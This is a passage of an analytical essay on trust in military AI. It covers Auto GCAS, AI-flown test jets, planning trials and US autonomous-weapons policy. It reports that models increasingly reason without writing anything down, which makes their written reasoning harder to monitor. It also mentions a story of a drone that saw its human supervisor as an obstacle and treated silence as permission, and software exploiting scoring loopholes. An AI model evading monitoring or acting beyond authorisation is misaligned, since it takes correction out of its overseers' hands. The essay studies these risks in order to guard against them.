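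Experiments with puzzles and car prices differ greatly from military missions. Air Force trials with operators come closer to testing the reliance that concerned Hamilton. Most of these experiments tested people who use an AI's answers, but his call for "more awareness" could equally apply to the engineers who build and repair the system.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives people a fairly direct way to look for the reasons behind what the models do. That method is becoming less dependable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026),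 that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. The institute tested this with mathematics problems, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

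A language model's written reasoning can therefore leave out much of what led to a decision. This affects armed forces that use language models for planning or analysis. A typical target recogniser or learned flight controller writes no reasoning, so engineers have to study it by other means.

### Testing or understanding

A sceptic could say that a commander needs to know how often a system fails, and that why it fails is a matter for engineers. Unlike an explanation of the system's decisions, testing can put a number on the failure rate. If a system completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in a thousand trials.

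But the number holds only if the trials resemble the missions, and an enemy will try to make the missions different. A tester who applied random shifts to the classifier with 10,000 inputs would see the total move by about 0.01, and almost never by as much as 0.05. The classifier would look very stable after thousands of trials, but an attacker could still move the total by 1. A red team narrows this gap by searching for the worst case, but it can find only the attacks it tries.

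An engineer who knows the classifier's weights can calculate, without running any trials, that changing each pixel by up to 0.01 never moves the total by more than 1, so any picture that scores above 1 is safe from that attack. Engineers can seldom calculate such tight guarantees for large networks, but even partial understanding helps testers choose what to test. Woo and Lee's success with patterns placed around a car suggests that the detector was using the surroundings to recognise cars, so a tester should try it with cars parked on unfamiliar ground.

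Explanations also need testing, because those in the visual puzzles raised people's confidence without changing their accuracy. When a mission closely resembles the trials, a commander should give more weight to measured reliability than to any explanation. Understanding the system matters more as conditions move away from those tested, which is likely in war.

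## What flight tests and aircraft in service show about trust

When Hamilton meets people who doubt AI, he tells them about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine in January 2022 that the military waited 14 years to require such technology because "people didn't trust it", and that at least 17 F-16 pilots died in that time in collisions it could have prevented.

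### How Auto GCAS won acceptance

The jet's software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground and there is almost no time left to recover, the software takes over the controls, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It is designed to act late because fighter pilots often fly low, and an earlier rescue would interrupt them.

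The Air Force began adding the system to its F-16s in 2014. By November 2023 it had saved 11 pilots who had passed out or become disoriented, according to *Teaming Up With AI*, a feature in *Military Officer* magazine (Seck, 2023). Hamilton gave no source for his figures, but they are plausible. Seventeen deaths in 14 years and 11 rescues in roughly nine years both work out to about 1.2 a year. The comparison is rough, since the number of jets and the hours they flew must have changed.

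His explanation for the delay is less convincing. Seck reports that the early system's false alarms and "nuisance pull-ups" irritated pilots, and that some disabled it. It proved effective after the technology improved and commanders made pilots use it. If the version that entered service in 2014 still pulled up unnecessarily, earlier versions were presumably no better, so some pilots may have had good reason to distrust them.

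RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that trust in military AI is hardest to establish at the level of the organisation, above that of the individual operator. Auto GCAS fits that argument, since pilots came to rely on it partly because commanders ordered them to keep it switched on.

### How far the analogy reaches

Engineers wrote Auto GCAS's rules for one narrow task, so they can list most of the situations in which the rules might fail. The task also hardly changes, because the terrain is fixed and enemies rarely try to disguise it. A machine-learned target recogniser has none of these advantages.

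The consequences of a mistake differ too. If Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than in a jet without it, and if it acts needlessly, it usually just annoys the pilot. A recogniser that labels a bus as a missile launcher can get the passengers killed. So the record of Auto GCAS supports Hamilton's point that distrust can lead to deaths, but it offers little support for trusting a learned system to choose targets. It offers somewhat more for trusting one as a backstop.

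Elsewhere Hamilton warned against relying on AI too much. This is consistent with his other remarks if the right level of trust depends on the task and the conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew misidentifies 5 per cent of vehicles in any weather, while an AI recogniser misidentifies 2 per cent on a clear day and 20 per cent in fog. A crew that ignores the recogniser on a clear day makes more than twice as many mistakes as it needs to. A crew that follows it in fog makes four times as many as it would unaided. Neither crew can correct its level of trust without knowing how the recogniser performs in each kind of weather.

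*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes one of the famous cases that count against Hamilton's argument. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system falsely reported an American missile launch. Although Petrov was right to distrust his system and Hamilton says the F-16 community was wrong to distrust theirs, neither case helps a crew decide whether to trust a system that is new to them.

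A crew also cannot find out whether an AI is trustworthy if they refuse to use it. Seck reports that in an early experiment under Air Combat Evolution, a DARPA programme on AI for air combat, one pilot kept turning off his AI assistant before it could help him because he was sure it would make mistakes. He may have been right, but with the assistant off nobody could tell. DARPA later fitted pilots in trainer jets with heart-rate and sweat sensors to measure their trust in the AI, but such sensors cannot establish whether the AI deserves that trust.

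### The Valkyrie flight

On 25 July 2023, two months after Hamilton told the drone story in London, machine-learned software flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for three hours over the test ranges at Eglin. The Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement, *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, quotes him as saying that the mission "proved out a multi-layer safety framework" and that the software solved a "tactically relevant" problem in the air.

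In preparation, the software first flew millions of hours in simulation. It then flew ten sorties on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing AI, according to a photo caption from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Engineers also ran it on Valkyrie hardware connected to a simulation, and then in ground tests. Each stage exposed the software to something the previous one left out, such as real air or the real aircraft's computer, while keeping the harm from a failure as small as possible.

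A safety layer is separate software, or a human pilot, that limits or overrides what an AI flying an aircraft may do. Hamilton did not list the layers of his framework, but in a typical arrangement with several layers, the learned software proposes a manoeuvre. Conventional software then checks whether the manoeuvre would break a fixed limit on height, speed or position, and blocks it or flies a recovery instead if it would. If that fails too, people monitoring the flight can take control or end it.

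This remedy differs from the two Hamilton proposed in 2022 because the limits can hold even if the learned software is brittle and nobody understands it. But engineers can build such a layer only for rules that a computer can check without relying on the AI. An altimeter is enough to check "Stay above 10,000 feet", for example. Enforcing "Do not attack a civilian lorry" would depend on the AI, because the aircraft first has to recognise the lorry, and image models are weakest at recognising things.

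The sortie showed that the software could control a real Valkyrie and that the simulations had been realistic enough to prepare it. It provided almost no evidence that the software was reliable. A system that failed on 19 flights out of 20 would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding on its first, so one success supports 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 95 per cent. If all ten X-62A sorties had also gone perfectly, and counted as the same kind of trial, that upper limit would fall to about 24 per cent.

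"Proved out" is also a strong phrase for the safety framework. Testers learn whether a safety layer works when the AI does something wrong, or when they provoke it into doing so. In its account, the laboratory does not say how often a layer intervened. A safe landing doesn't show this, because a flight could end safely after a dozen interventions or none.

Hamilton was more measured in January 2024. At an online event covered in *AI-enabled Valkyrie drone teases future of US Air Force fleet* (Demarest, 2024), he called the Valkyrie a great test bed but said people had to "give it some space" while it manoeuvred, because it "may do things differently than a human". He saw a benefit in that, since some of what pilots do now may not be the best approach.

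He is probably right, but a pilot watching from a nearby cockpit may be unable to tell a clever manoeuvre from one that exploits a loophole in the scoring. The drone in his 2023 story also did something no human would have expected. Supervising the software means overriding some unfamiliar behaviour, but overriding all of it would lose the benefit Hamilton hoped for. Knowing why the software makes its decisions, as he wants to, therefore matters more here than it does for a system like Auto GCAS, which pilots can judge by whether it pulled up at the right moment.

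At the same event, he imagined himself in a fighter with several drones carrying out missions for him. He said AI has "got to empower the decision-maker", evidently meaning a human. In his drone story, the human decision-maker had been an obstacle to the machine.

### From the X-62A to VENOM

On 2 May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, spent an hour in the X-62A while its AI and a human-flown F-16 chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to fire a missile. Defense One (2024) reports that the contest was roughly even and that the human pilot had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader* reports that Kendall said afterward he would trust this AI to decide whether to launch weapons.

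That conclusion goes well beyond what he saw. An AI that turns tightly behind another jet shows that it can fly, but in a prearranged duel it never has to work out whether the other aircraft is an enemy. Kendall later described how the two jets kept sinking to a floor of 10,000 feet, where the AI "would pop the airplane back up" and resume the fight. His description doesn't make clear whether the learned software or a safety layer did this, and an observer in the cockpit might not notice the difference.

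The Air Force now has more aircraft for such tests. Under a programme called VENOM, it has modified six F-16s at Eglin so that AI can fly them. King (2026), in *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, writes that the jets began flying in June 2026 to check that the modifications were safe, and that an AI agent controlled one in flight in July. DARPA told Svan of *Stars and Stripes* that a pilot can change between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". The human pilot handled the takeoff and stayed ready to take over. Engineers added the equipment without changing the jet's core software, which lets them develop it faster.

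The pilot with the switch is a safeguard, and probably a very good one for test flying, because test pilots expect trouble and have little else to do but watch for it. DARPA's longer-term aim is for one pilot to oversee a team of uncrewed aircraft. That pilot will have less attention for each aircraft and may be under fire, so a good safety record in VENOM would be weaker evidence about that arrangement than about the software itself. The most useful data the programme could publish is how often pilots take back control and why, but neither King nor Svan gives a figure.

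### Kendall's case for letting AI act

In July 2026, after leaving office, Kendall spoke at a discussion held by the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said (Defense News, 2026). He thought the best tool was a simulator in which crews in mock cockpits fight alongside simulated drones, because they can run many more trials there than in the air. He wanted the drones to take part next in Red Flag, the Air Force's main air combat exercise in Nevada. He worried that the service would use early setbacks as an excuse to "retreat".

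The drones he had in mind are Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets that would fly with crewed fighters. The Air Force wants 100 to 150 of them at first and eventually 1,000. Kendall said that in the simulations, the side with the drones was beating the side without them and losing no crewed fighters. A young pilot had told him that "these things are going to save our lives". But a simulated drone works as well as its programmers assume, so the results are good evidence that reliable drones would be worth having and little evidence about whether real ones will be reliable.

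Kendall also argued for giving machines more authority. In remarks reported by Military Times (2026), he said to "let the AI do it" when AI becomes better than people at deciding whom to kill, adding that "you got to be confident of that". He wanted the machine to start out better than a human at their best, and tests to verify that it does what its designers intended. To meet this demanding standard, testers would need to measure people and AI on the same decisions in the same conditions.

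His example was a rifle range where targets pop up and the soldier decides whether to shoot. He could easily imagine AI being perfect at that. AI might be, since a range has a known set of targets and none of them is disguised as a civilian.

### The 2025 planning trials

The Air Force has compared people and AI directly, though on a planning task. In summer 2025, it held the second Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, one of a series of short experiments, in Las Vegas. Six company teams and one Air Force team built software to help operators match a weapon and an aircraft to a target. Crews using the software then competed against crews without it.

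Maj. Gen. Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten possible plans, while the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. The software was therefore about 120 times as fast, or about 400 times as fast per plan.

Some of the software's plans would not have worked, however. The general described one that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather, when the weapon's sensor might not detect it. He described no other kind of error and gave no error rate for the software or the crews. Without both rates, nobody can tell from the trial whether the software made worse plans than people or just made more plans.

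The missing rates also affect the speed advantage. If an officer needed a minute (an invented figure) to check each plan, the ten plans would take just over ten minutes instead of eight seconds, and the advantage over a crew that needs 16 minutes would fall from 120 times to about one and a half. The crew's own plans would need some checking too. The general expected a human to remain in the loop for the foreseeable future. He blamed some of the faults on the two-week format, which left too little time to build in checks.

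Giving AI small tasks is one way to keep the checking manageable. Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people still have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like when the uses are narrow. Auto GCAS is an extreme case, since every pilot knows what a needless pull-up feels like. But keeping tasks small limits what the Air Force can gain, because AI is most valuable on problems too large for anyone to have a sense of what the results should look like.

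The trials were still running in July 2026. According to a caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, the organisers designed the experiment's software environment so that AI tools could move directly to classified command networks. The tools may therefore move from trial to real use quickly.

### What US policy requires

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although many people inside the Pentagon once believed it did, as a former official whose office rewrote the rules recalls in War on the Rocks. Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and which the Pentagon revised in January 2023, sets conditions for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises what has to happen before such a weapon enters service:

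- Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures, and that it is robust enough to make failures unlikely and limit their consequences.
- If it cannot complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, and they must have training and doctrine that cover its capabilities and limitations.
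- If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again.
- Three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding.

The directive contains modest versions of both remedies Hamilton proposed in 2022. It calls for robustness without setting a failure rate, and it requires operators to understand what a weapon can do, but not why it made a particular decision. The second condition also addresses the drone in his story, which treated silence as permission.

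The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", although Congress must now be told of any waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Jack Shanahan's confidence that the Pentagon's process would have caught Hamilton's rogue drone therefore rested on a review that had no track record, at least as of 2019.

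The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons. Planning software like that in the Las Vegas trials can shape a decision to kill without meeting its definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would close much of this gap.

The rules may have changed since then. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), cites "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, but also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable.

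NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democratic members of Congress feared the update would weaken safety rules. A Senate bill would put parts of the directive's testing regime into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. A defence official replied that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But according to the Congressional Research Service, the directive provides for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires human judgement over the use of force, which people can exercise when deciding when and where to use a weapon.

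Evidence on whether testing capacity has kept up is indirect. The June order calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and for standard test methods within 120 days, which suggests that the White House thought the existing arrangements inadequate. Demand for testing is certainly growing, and the Air Force hopes to own a thousand drones. Kendall described testers on the AI-flown F-16 collecting data in flight, running a million simulations overnight and flying adjusted software the next day. That is a sensible way to develop an experimental jet, but in a fielded weapon each such change could require a new evaluation.

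### Faster fielding or more testing

Hamilton's own figures support an argument for speed. If Auto GCAS saves about 1.2 pilots a year, each year of delay meant about one more death, and another year of testing was justified only if it prevented something worse. Supporters add that rivals will not wait. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) cites experts who warned of "fast and reckless" enemy AI agents that may operate with less oversight. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls AI "indispensable", much as Hamilton did, and promises to move from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the whole service. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to address a purchasing system too slow for the technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

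Some advocates of speed also object to requiring explainability. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that if lawyers and compliance officers define trust around it, the military will adopt little AI and will mainly ensure that it has someone to blame when things go wrong. The objection has some merit, because explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. But without explanations, trust has to depend more on testing, so this is a weak argument for reducing both.

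The case for testing is stronger for software than for human crews because every copy of a program has the same flaws. An enemy gains little from a decoy that one pilot in a thousand misreads, but if a thousand drones run the same recognition software and it misreads the decoy, they may all misread it on the same day.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard against this than it sounds, particularly when the human is given wrong information. NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report shows that a false label can get through a process the Pentagon describes as always having a human in the loop, though it does not establish that AI caused the error.

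Testing and speed conflict less than the two camps suggest. Faults in the early Auto GCAS led pilots to switch it off, which delayed its benefits. Kendall fears that early setbacks will lead to a retreat, which is a reason to look for faults in a simulator first. But engineers also improved Auto GCAS after it entered service, so testers cannot expect to find every problem beforehand. The Air Force could reasonably move fast with backstops and with planning aids whose output people have time to check. It has much less reason to hurry a weapon that picks its own targets, because the first sign of a fault may be a strike on the wrong people.
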